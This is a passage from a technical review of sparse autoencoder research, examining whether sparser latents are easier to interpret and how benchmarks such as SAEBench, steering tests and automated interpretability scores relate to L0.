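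An SAE can describe that circle in at least two ways. It can use four latents at right angles, with two active for most days, or seven latents, one for each day. The seven-latent description has a lower L0, and its latents are easier to label because each fires on a single day. But the order of the days, including Sunday being next to Monday, exists only in how the seven directions are arranged, so a person who reads the active latents one at a time would not see it.

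The circle may be one two-dimensional feature, or it may be seven ordinary features whose directions lie near one another because neighbouring days appear in similar contexts. We can't tell which from the positions of the points. Ivanitskiy and colleagues accept that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, but say sparse coding can still help find them or their local structure. For the days of the week, that would mean interpreting seven latents as a group, even though only one is active on any given token.

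## Are sparse latents easier to understand than denser alternatives?

SAE latents score higher on interpretability tests than neurons and several other kinds of unit, and this finding did much to establish the method. But SAEs differ from those alternatives in more than sparsity, so sparsity alone may not explain the higher scores. Among sparse units, the sparser ones are not reliably easier to understand, and some latents that fire on a large share of tokens carry information that the model uses.

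### The 2023 comparisons

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They compared the latents with neurons, random directions, and the directions found by two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA finds directions along which the distribution of activations is as far as possible from a bell curve.

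For each rating, GPT-4 read five text fragments on which a unit was strongly active and wrote a description of the unit. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the unit's value on every token of ten more fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description didn't help.

In the early layers, the latents scored far higher on average than any of the alternatives. But by layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the latents had almost no lead. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that latents near the output are often best explained by which words they make more likely, and their scoring method didn't use that information.

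The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The one that scored 0.55 responded to the letter W and words beginning with it, and the one that scored −0.11 was described as "actions performed by a subject or object". So an SAE's latents could score well above neurons even if many of them had not been described well.

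In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Their main SAE had 4,096 latents. They trusted human judgment more than any automated metric, so one author rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater formed a hypothesis about each unit and gave points for confidence in the hypothesis, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens that the unit made more likely. Bricken and colleagues considered scores above 8 out of 14 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis.

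The rater scored several ranges of activation strength for each of the 162 latents and neurons, so these medians come from 412 ratings. A polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning if the rater sees only the examples that activate it most strongly. Latents have a milder form of this problem. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share was 25% among its weakest activations and 98% among its strongest. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

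Bricken and colleagues also had Claude read a description of a unit and judge which tokens the unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is better evidence about the model than a description of what activates a latent, because SAE training uses no information about the model's output.

### How much of the gap is due to sparsity?

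These comparisons show that latents are easier to describe than neurons, but they don't show why. The neurons in Bricken and colleagues' model are 512 fixed axes, while their SAE fitted 4,096 directions to 8 billion activations. PCA directions have to be perpendicular and can't outnumber the entries in the activation vector. A latent also has a bias that keeps it inactive on weak matches, whereas a PCA direction is active on everything on one side of the origin. Bricken and colleagues also left out 460 latents that fired rarely or never.

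Cunningham and colleagues ruled out some of these explanations. An SAE with fewer latents than the activation vector has entries scored about as well as wider ones, so the advantage doesn't come from having more directions. They also made PCA and ICA as sparse as an SAE by keeping only the K most active directions for each token, with K equal to the SAE's average L0. This closed only a small part of the interpretability gap, so interpretability depends on which directions a code uses as well as on a low L0.

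The most direct test of whether sparsity produces better directions is to train the same autoencoder without the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues did this in a different experiment, where the model had to complete a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. They replaced latent values with those from a version of the sentence containing a different name, and counted how many replacements it took to change the model's answer. The sparse dictionaries needed fewer replacements than PCA, but a dictionary trained without the penalty did not. This is good evidence for sparsity as a training target, but the experiment measures how few latents carry a piece of information, not how easily a person can understand each one.

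Part of the latents' advantage in the automated scores may come from the test's design. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that a latent that rarely fires is inactive on most random text. If the test mixes the strongest examples with random ones, the judge only has to distinguish strong activations from zeros. A neuron that is active on most tokens is harder to judge, because the judge has to predict how strongly it fires each time. When Cunningham and colleagues repeated their test with only random fragments, all the scores fell, but the latents still scored highest, most clearly in the early layers. They thought this version was unfair to latents, since a small random sample contains few strong activations. The human ratings are less open to the objection that the test is easier for latents, because the rater examined the whole range of activation strengths.

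Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether latents were more interpretable when their activity was more concentrated, meaning near zero on most tokens and large on a few. They measured concentration using skew and kurtosis, and reported correlations with the interpretability score of between 0.15 and 0.24. A correlation of 0.24 would account for only about 6% of the variation in that score between latents.

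### Ratings of different kinds of SAE

In human and automated ratings by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, JumpReLU latents were only about as interpretable as Gated ones, even though JumpReLU SAEs consistently had better reconstruction at the same L0. This counts against using sparsity and reconstruction together as a guide to interpretability, because if they were a good guide, improving the tradeoff between them should also produce clearer latents. All the SAEs in that comparison were sparse, so the ratings can't show whether sparsity itself helps.

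When a judge scores a latent using a written description, a low score may mean that the latent is incoherent or that the language model described a coherent latent poorly. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2025), by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, tests latents without written descriptions. In one of its tests, the judge sees several passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. If the judge succeeds, the activating passages have something recognizable in common, even if no one has described it. People can do the same task, so Paulo and Belrose could compare the automated scores with human judgments. Simple latents still have an advantage, since it's easier to find the odd one out when all the other passages contain the same word.

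### Units that fire rarely but make no sense

The latents that fire least often in an SAE can be the least interpretable. In Bricken and colleagues' main SAE, 292 of the 4,096 latents fired on fewer than one token in a million. Across their SAEs, latents like these formed a separate cluster, and almost none of them were interpretable, while almost all of those in the more active cluster were. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the rare cluster was probably an artifact of training rather than a property of the language model.

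Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, saw something similar when replicating the work on another one-layer model. More than half of the latents in his SAE fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of them fired together. He could not work out what the shared direction represented. These latents fire so rarely that they add little to the average L0, which means an SAE can have a low L0 even if half its dictionary is useless.

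Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried to build sparsity into the language model itself. They trained models whose neurons typically fired one at a time, which should have eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explained this with a small example. Suppose four equally common features, A, B, C and D, never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two unrelated meanings, even though there is no other neuron for it to overlap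 with.

The example doesn't apply directly to SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct activations rather than predict tokens. Bricken and colleagues note that a squared-error loss does not necessarily reward this kind of mixing and can even favor units with a single meaning. But the example does refute the general claim that a unit must have one meaning if few units are active at once.

### Encoders with similar L0 and different scores

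*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) compares three ways of computing a sparse code. It proves that an ordinary SAE encoder can't recover every sparse code, even when the activations contain enough information to do so. On synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, an iterative method called sparse coding matched the true feature values more closely than an SAE did.

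They then trained three models on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents and the same L1 coefficient. The first was a standard SAE. The second replaced the encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has an extra hidden layer. The third used sparse coding, which had no learned encoder and took 100 optimization steps to find each code. To measure interpretability, GPT-4o described 500 latents from each model, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the descriptions to pick out which of at least ten new examples activated each latent. The F1 score combines the share of picks that were correct with the share of activating examples that were picked.

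| Method | L0 | Normalized error | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 35.7 | 0.061 | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 31.1 | 0.055 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 18.6 | 0.070 | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder had only 13% fewer active latents than the standard SAE but a much higher interpretability score. Sparse coding had about half as many active latents as the standard SAE and scored about the same. A researcher who picked the model with the lowest L0 would have chosen sparse coding over the MLP encoder, which had the most interpretable latents.

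The MLP encoder had both a lower L0 and a lower reconstruction error than the standard SAE, so ranking the two by the sparsity–reconstruction frontier would have given the right order. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using L0 alone than against using it together with reconstruction error. But the two differed only slightly on both measures, which would not have led anyone to expect such a large difference in F1. O'Neill and colleagues said that the MLP's advantage still needed explaining.

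These numbers warrant caution for several reasons. When half the examples activate the latent, a judge that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67, so a median of 0.6 is poor. The descriptions were based on each latent's ten strongest activations, so they can miss other meanings at lower strengths. Sparse coding never set a value to exactly zero, and its L0 of 18.6 excludes values below 0.00001. O'Neill and colleagues also said they had not optimized sparse coding for an experiment of this size and blamed its low score on poor training.

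The MLP's high score also doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the features that the MLP's latents represent. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't access. O'Neill and colleagues replied that a simple encoder is too restrictive, since a transformer's activations result from many rounds of computation. The F1 scores can't settle this disagreement because they measure only how well descriptions predict activations.

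### Combining SAEs

A simple way to raise L0 without changing any latent is to use several SAEs at once. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight at a time by bagging or boosting. In bagging, they trained eight SAEs from different random starting points and averaged the reconstructions. In boosting, they trained the SAEs one after another, each on the error left by the earlier ones, and summed the reconstructions. Either way, the result is equivalent to a single dictionary containing all the latents. If each of the eight had an L0 of 50, the combined L0 would be 400.

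The ensembles had a higher L0 than the single SAEs, but their automated interpretability scores were similar or higher. On Gemma 2 2B, a single SAE scored 0.803, the bagged ensemble 0.799 and the boosted ensemble 0.814. On Pythia-160M, the corresponding scores were 0.840, 0.857 and 0.852. On a one-layer model, boosting raised the score from 0.690 to 0.863, although the single SAE's score was very uncertain. Boosting also increased the variance explained on Gemma 2 2B from 92.0% to 99.5%. Gadgil and colleagues concluded that total L0 is not a reliable proxy for interpretability in ensembles.

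Bagging pools the latents of separate SAEs without changing them, so it can't make any of them harder to understand. The boosting result is more informative because the later SAEs were trained only on the error left by earlier ones, and could have learned noise. Judging by the example descriptions, they tended to learn more specific concepts instead. For example, on Pythia-160M, the first SAE had a latent for programming terms in general, and the last had one for technology text containing terms such as "syntax error" and "Java".

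Gadgil and colleagues also trained a single SAE with the same number of latents and the same target L0 as the whole boosted ensemble. It scored 0.805 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.852 on Pythia-160M, so it was no less interpretable than the smaller and sparser SAE. Unlike the sweeps that vary L0 within one method, this comparison also changes width, so we can't tell from it what effect L0 has by itself. A larger dictionary may have more specific latents, which could offset any harm from a higher L0.

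A high L0 still makes an explanation longer, and some of the extra latents can be redundant. SAEs that differ only in their initial weights learn some of the same latents, so a bagged ensemble, which combines such SAEs, may contain several near-copies of one latent. To test the practical effect, Gadgil and colleagues took a classifier that had wrongly learned to predict a person's profession from gender and removed the 20 latents most associated with gender. On Pythia-70M, the bagged ensemble corrected less of the bias than a single SAE for three of four pairs of professions and about the same for the fourth, perhaps because copies of the removed latents remained. On Pythia-160M, however, it corrected more for all four pairs.

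### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Researchers call a latent dense if it fires often, usually on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents seem to contradict the idea behind SAEs that each feature is absent most of the time. They are also hard to label, because a list of the tokens that activate them looks like ordinary text. For these reasons, researchers have often treated dense latents as training defects and penalized them, as in Gemma Scope 2. However, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that dense latents became more interpretable in sparser SAEs.

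Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates dense latents or they reflect something in the model's activations. They took an SAE from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equally large set of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

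This experiment shows that dense latents come from particular directions in the activations. If the training method produced dense latents regardless of the data, they would have reappeared after removing those directions. But the experiment doesn't show that the directions mean anything or that the model uses them.

Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents tend to come in opposite pairs. For each latent i, they computed

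sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(encoderᵢ, encoderⱼ) × cos(decoderᵢ, decoderⱼ)

where cos is the cosine similarity between two directions. If two latents point in exactly opposite directions, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues did not find any such duplicates. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

The pairs make sense if the model represents a quantity that can be positive or negative, such as how far the current token comes before or after the average position in a sentence. A latent can't have a negative value, so the SAE needs one latent for each side of zero, and one or the other will be active on nearly every token. Ten such quantities could add nearly 10 to the L0, so an SAE with a target L0 of 10 would have almost no active latents left to represent anything else.

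Sun and colleagues then sorted dense latents by what they seemed to represent. Before layer 10, the directions of some latents track the distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph. Latents that track the distance from the start of the text appear throughout the model. A model would plausibly keep this positional information on every token, since predicting a period requires tracking how long the sentence has run. Other latents track parts of speech. In layer 25, some latents raise or lower the probability of words that begin with a certain letter. One of these fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.

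Another group seems to control how confident the model is. These latents lie mostly in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. They made up only about 0.4% of all latents in the layer 25 SAE, but 40% of its dense latents. Their activating tokens showed no clear pattern. But when Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one pair from the model's activations, its predictions became less spread out over different tokens. The effect was much smaller when they froze the scaling factor in the model's normalization step, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence through that step. This is causal evidence that a dense latent can affect the model's predictions even if a person reading its examples would call it meaningless. Other latents in the group had almost no effect when removed, and their function is unknown.

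The most unusual group of latents seems to change meaning from one text to another. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other while it continued a passage, and had a language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The judge found 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, and 71% when they came from other passages. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may use these directions to track the current topic, but they can't rule out a general meaning that nobody has identified.

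If that interpretation is right, no single description could predict where such a latent fires, so it would get a low automated score even if researchers understood it well. The confidence latents would also score badly, because their function shows up in the model's output rather than in the text that activates them. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that dense latents are defective.

A penalty on frequent firing can't change what the model represents, but it might lead the SAE to omit a quantity like sentence position or, as in the weather example, split it into easily labelled latents for early, middle and late tokens. In the second case, a reader would see separate categories where the model has a continuous scale.

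## What improves and what worsens as fewer latents are allowed to fire?

To isolate the effect of sparsity, researchers have to vary L0 and hold everything else fixed. Most of the comparisons above also changed something else, such as the encoder or the number of latents. Karvonen and colleagues came close to this when they trained the SAEs for SAEBench. They used seven training methods and three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents), and for each combination they aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. They did this for one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, producing over 200 SAEs. The methods that rely on a penalty missed some targets, so the actual L0 values ranged from about 20 to 1,000.

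Five of the methods are familiar: the ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. P-Anneal modifies the L1 penalty. Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced them in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

### The eight tests

SAEBench includes loss recovered, which measures reconstruction, and the automated interpretability score. Its other six tests use concepts that people have already labelled.

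Sparse probing finds the latent whose activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as being in French, and measures how accurately that latent alone classifies new texts. The absorption test uses the first letters of words. A latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of the tokens that start with S but miss the rest, because more specific latents represent the letter on those tokens. The test measures how much of the first-letter information those other latents carry.

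The remaining tests change latent values and measure the effect. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the kind of test that Gadgil and colleagues used on ensembles, where removing 20 gender-related latents should stop a classifier from relying on gender to predict profession. The score is the resulting gain in accuracy, as a share of the possible gain, on data where gender and profession are unrelated. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained without the bias reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

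Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. Removing the latents for accountants should make the accountant classifier less accurate without affecting the others. If the accountant classifier's accuracy falls by 10 percentage points and the others' accuracy falls by 2 on average, the score is 0.08.

RAVEL tests whether latents keep different facts apart. It copies some latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". Ideally, the language model then places Paris in Japan but still completes a sentence about the language of Paris with "French". The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

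The unlearning test sets biology-related latents to negative values and measures how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology, provided that it still answers unrelated questions correctly. Gemma 2 2B performed well enough on only one of the existing question sets for a drop in accuracy to be meaningful, so the test provides little evidence here.

### How the scores change with L0

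Karvonen and colleagues reported these trends, mainly for the widest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B:

| Test | As L0 falls |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Often improves |
| Loss recovered | Worsens |
| RAVEL | Worsens |
| TPP | Worsens |
| Absorption | Worsens (more absorption) |
| Sparse probing | Sometimes best at moderate L0 |
| SCR | Usually best somewhere between 20 and 200 |

Automated interpretability is the only one of these tests on which SAEs with the lowest L0 tend to score best. SAEs with an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range, scored unexpectedly high on TPP and RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when few latents can fire, each has to combine several concepts, which makes the concepts harder to separate. If so, a sparser SAE can have latents that are easier to describe but worse at separating concepts.

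RAVEL scores are better at high L0, which may be partly due to the test's design. The test involves learning which latent values to copy, and an SAE with more active latents offers more to choose from. SCR results also fit poorly with the explanation based on combined concepts. SCR is closely related to TPP, since both remove the latents for one concept and measure the effect on classifiers, but SCR scores don't favor high L0 as TPP scores do. Karvonen and colleagues call this difference confusing in their summary of the benchmark.

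They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. The best value depends on how much weight each test gets, which is why they decline to combine the tests into a single score. It also depends on the model and layer. In an earlier round of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the best L0 for sparse probing varied significantly between layers. On Pythia-160M, the tests that use labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns, perhaps because such a small model represents those concepts weakly.

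Many of these scores depend strongly on L0, so Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing training methods across L0 values from 20 to 200, as researchers already do for reconstruction.

### Matryoshka SAEs and the frontier

Matryoshka SAEs did poorly on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-Anneal and ReLU. But among the widest SAEs with a typical L0, Matryoshka had the best scores on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and nearly the best on sparse probing. It led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. A researcher who relied on the frontier would have chosen BatchTopK over the method that did best on half of the tests.

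The rankings of other methods also depended on the metric. Gated SAEs reconstructed better than P-Anneal SAEs but had more absorption. ReLU SAEs were the worst at reconstruction, but those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 did better than any other SAE on sparse probing with a single latent.

The frontier still seems useful for spotting a much worse method, but not for choosing among good ones. ReLU SAEs came last on it, and every other method also beat them on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But Karvonen and colleagues often couldn't find clear differences on the other tests among the five newer methods that aimed mainly at better reconstruction.

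Matryoshka's advantage shrinks or disappears in narrower SAEs, and above an L0 of 200 Matryoshka is often no better than the alternatives. On Pythia-160M, its advantage on SCR disappeared. Rankings can also depend on details of training. In the first release of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other kinds, but they had the most after Karvonen and colleagues improved their training. They believe a large number of dead latents caused the original result.

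### Does a higher L0 have to reduce interpretability?

In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, at k = 32 and k = 128. They scored the SAEs with SAEBench's automated interpretability test. As is usual, the SAE with 128 active latents tended to be less interpretable than the one with 32, for both methods.

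They then trained a single SAE with a different loss, HierarchicalTopK. An ordinary TopK loss with k = 128 measures the reconstruction error once, after all 128 latents have contributed. The hierarchical loss measures the error using only the strongest latent, then the strongest two, and so on up to 128, and averages the results. Suppose only three latents are active. If an SAE's errors after one, two and three latents are 5, 2 and 1, its ordinary loss is 1 and its hierarchical loss is about 2.7. A second SAE with errors of 9, 6 and 1 has the same ordinary loss, but its hierarchical loss is about 5.3. The hierarchical loss therefore rewards an SAE whose strongest few latents already give a good approximation.

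This SAE had almost the same automated score with 128 active latents as with 32. It also reconstructed at least as well as the SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues trained separately for each sparsity level. So a higher L0 doesn't have to make latents harder to describe. The lower scores of the ordinary SAEs at k = 128 may instead come from how training with a large k shapes the dictionary. This evidence comes from one model and one automated test, but it fits the earlier finding that L0 had no significant effect on automated scores in SAEs for Gemma 3 1B.

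The result also means that a person can read fewer latents than the L0 used in training. With HierarchicalTopK, a researcher can keep the 32 strongest latents for a quick reading and use all 128 when accuracy matters more. This works less well with an ordinary SAE. When Balagansky and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at k = 128 and then reduced k, more of the SAEs' latents almost stopped firing.

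### Interpretability and steering

Many researchers want to use latents for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, covering three language models, five training methods and six L0 levels from about 50 to 820.

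As in SAEBench, automated scores tended to fall gradually as L0 rose. On absorption, however, Wang and colleagues reported less in sparser SAEs, whereas Karvonen and colleagues reported more. The two groups used the same benchmark. They trained their SAEs on different text, but that doesn't obviously explain the reversal. Karvonen and colleagues' result fits better with the usual account of absorption, in which an SAE reduces L0 by having a specific latent fire in place of a general one.

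Wang and colleagues tested steering with 100 latents from each SAE. A judge model separately rated how well the steered text expressed the latent's concept, kept to the topic of the instruction, and read fluently, each from 0 to 2. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them made the score zero. They compared the SAEs in pairs using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no tendency. The result was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs.

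The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

| Approximate L0 | Rank correlation between interpretability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the correlation at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. The rows also mix SAEs from three language models, so differences between the models could explain some of the pattern. Still, the results don't suggest that a high interpretability score predicts good steering at every L0.

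Wang and colleagues suspected that many latents are no good for steering, regardless of their descriptions. They amplified each latent after a neutral phrase and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. Keeping only latents with large effects raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 on Qwen2.5-3B, and from 0.14 to 0.29 on Gemma 2 9B. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage improvement in steering score was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

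They conclude that interpretability doesn't predict usefulness for the latents that steer best. But the correlation uses each SAE's percentage improvement from selecting latents, not how well it steered afterwards. An SAE that starts with a very low score can double it more easily than one that starts higher. Since the more interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, they could have improved by a smaller percentage and still steered better afterwards. The result therefore shows only that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selecting latents.

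Even the improved scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2. Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that simple baselines have beaten SAEs elsewhere, with logistic regression better at detecting concepts and prompting better at steering.

### Fewer latents with a larger share of the activation

SAEBench's automated score averages over 1,000 randomly chosen latents, so a latent that hardly ever fires counts as much as one that fires constantly. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, such a sample has only about a 15% chance of including any of the ten most active. Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that this hides problems in the latents that matter most to someone reading an explanation.

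They start with four requirements for a dictionary that people can use to explain a model: each concept has one latent, each latent has one concept, the dictionary covers all the concepts, and every latent is used. They also require that few latents fire on each input, but only to keep explanations short enough to read, not as part of what makes the latents correct.

To measure how much each latent contributes, they define its dominance on an input x as its share of the total activation:

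ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

Here fᵢ(x) is the value of latent i. If three latents fire with values of 8, 1 and 1, their dominances are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A latent's mean dominance is its average over many inputs, including those where it does not fire.

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the activation on each input, and in some SAEs they accounted for over 30%. This concentration tended to increase as L0 fell. On GPT-2 Small, it was higher in sparser SAEs for 17 of 18 combinations of width and training method.

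Having fewer active latents does not fully explain this, because the mean dominance of all the latents in an SAE adds up to 1 at any L0. Some latents can gain a larger share only if others lose it. Zhang and Wang suggest that a stricter limit on L0 may mostly silence minor latents and concentrate activation in the major ones, instead of dividing it into finer concepts. Another possible cause is the dense latents described earlier, such as those for sentence position. An SAE may need them at any L0, so they would take a larger share as the limit tightened.

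### Are the dominant latents harder to understand?

Zhang and Wang sorted the latents of each SAE into four equal groups by mean dominance and sampled from every group. They also changed the interpretability test from judging whether a latent fires to ranking how strongly it fires. The judge model reads the latent's description and ranks three examples, one each from its low, medium and high activations. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six, or about 17%. This test is fairer to latents that fire on most tokens, because it checks whether the description explains when they fire strongly.

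On average, the judge ranked all three examples correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference varied by training method:

| Method | Most dominant quarter (% correct) | Difference from the other latents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | −4.0 |
| P-Anneal | 67.1 | −3.2 |
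| ReLU | 60.5 | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8 | +1.7 |

The average gap is small, at 2.3 points, and about a third of the SAEs had no such gap, so equal weighting distorts the overall score only slightly. Even if the most dominant quarter of latents received all the weight, the average would fall only from about 63.5% to 61.8%. But the gap is larger for TopK and BatchTopK, two of the most common methods, and the few most dominant latents could be worse than the rest of that quarter.

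The average gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fired about equally often, asked for longer descriptions, or used different models to write and judge the descriptions. They found a similar weakness in dominant latents on synthetic data, where they knew the correct concepts and didn't need a judge. The differences were not statistically significant for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. Zhang and Wang suggest this might be because the ones they tested had a high L0.

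Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

L0 can't reveal this problem if the redundant latents fire at different times. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample but only 7 times together, so when either fired, the pair usually added just 1 to the L0. Their decoder directions were similar but not identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations made the same target word, "aim", more likely by a similar amount. The two latents would therefore look different to someone reading the contexts they fired on,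 even though their effects on the model's output were much alike.

These findings don't show that lowering L0 makes the dominant latents harder to describe. Sparser SAEs have more concentrated activation, and dominant latents are somewhat harder to describe than other latents, but only latents within the same SAE were compared for the second finding. The typical latent could become easier to describe as L0 falls while the few latents that account for most of the activation do not. Dominance also measures a latent's share of the activation, which may differ from its share of the effect on the model's output.

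### How much noise is in the tests?

All these comparisons depend on the tests being reliable. In May 2026, Chanin, who helped develop SAEBench, audited six of its tests of general quality, leaving out absorption and unlearning. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed, so any difference in the scores was noise.

Chanin used this noise to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to show a real difference. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because s is estimated from only five runs, the threshold for 95% confidence is 2.78 times s√2, or about 3.93s.

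| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

TPP is especially noisy. With 20 latents removed, as in SAEBench's main results, the average score was 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.016. Two SAEs' scores would have to differ by about 0.063, which is more than the average score, for the difference to be distinguishable from noise.

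The threshold for automated interpretability is low enough for some effects of L0 to be detectable. If the noise is similar for Qwen3-8B, the drop of about 0.04 between two of its SAEs described earlier would be well above the threshold. But the earlier scores for single and combined SAEs on Gemma 2 2B are too close to rank.

These thresholds cover only the noise from repeating a test, and retraining the same kind of SAE adds more. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and calculated 34 scores for each one. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the versions: four measures of reconstruction, the RAVEL score, and two scores from a larger sparse probing test that uses 113 datasets. Automated interpretability was not among them. Reconstruction error was the most stable measure, which may help explain why researchers rely on it, but stability doesn't make it a measure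 of interpretability.

### Do the tests measure quality?

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tracked four SAEs as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents removed, their SCR and TPP scores fell over the course of training. For two of the SAEs, SCR also fell with only 10 removed. Chanin treats this as a clear sign of a faulty test, because falling scores imply that training makes an SAE worse.

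That inference may not hold, because an SAE can get worse in some respects as it trains. For example, Karvonen and colleagues note that absorption increases with training time, and absorption could make it harder to remove a concept by deleting a few latents.

Chanin's tests on synthetic data are stronger evidence. They used 35 SAEs trained on activations built from known features, so Chanin could measure how closely each dictionary matched the correct directions. Sparse probing with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with this match when the task was to detect a single feature that the SAE was wide enough to represent. For TPP with 10 latents removed, the correlation was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 latents removed but −0.64 with 500, so whether better dictionaries tended to score higher or lower depended on how many latents were removed. Even with 10 removed, a perfect dictionary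 scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained SAEs.

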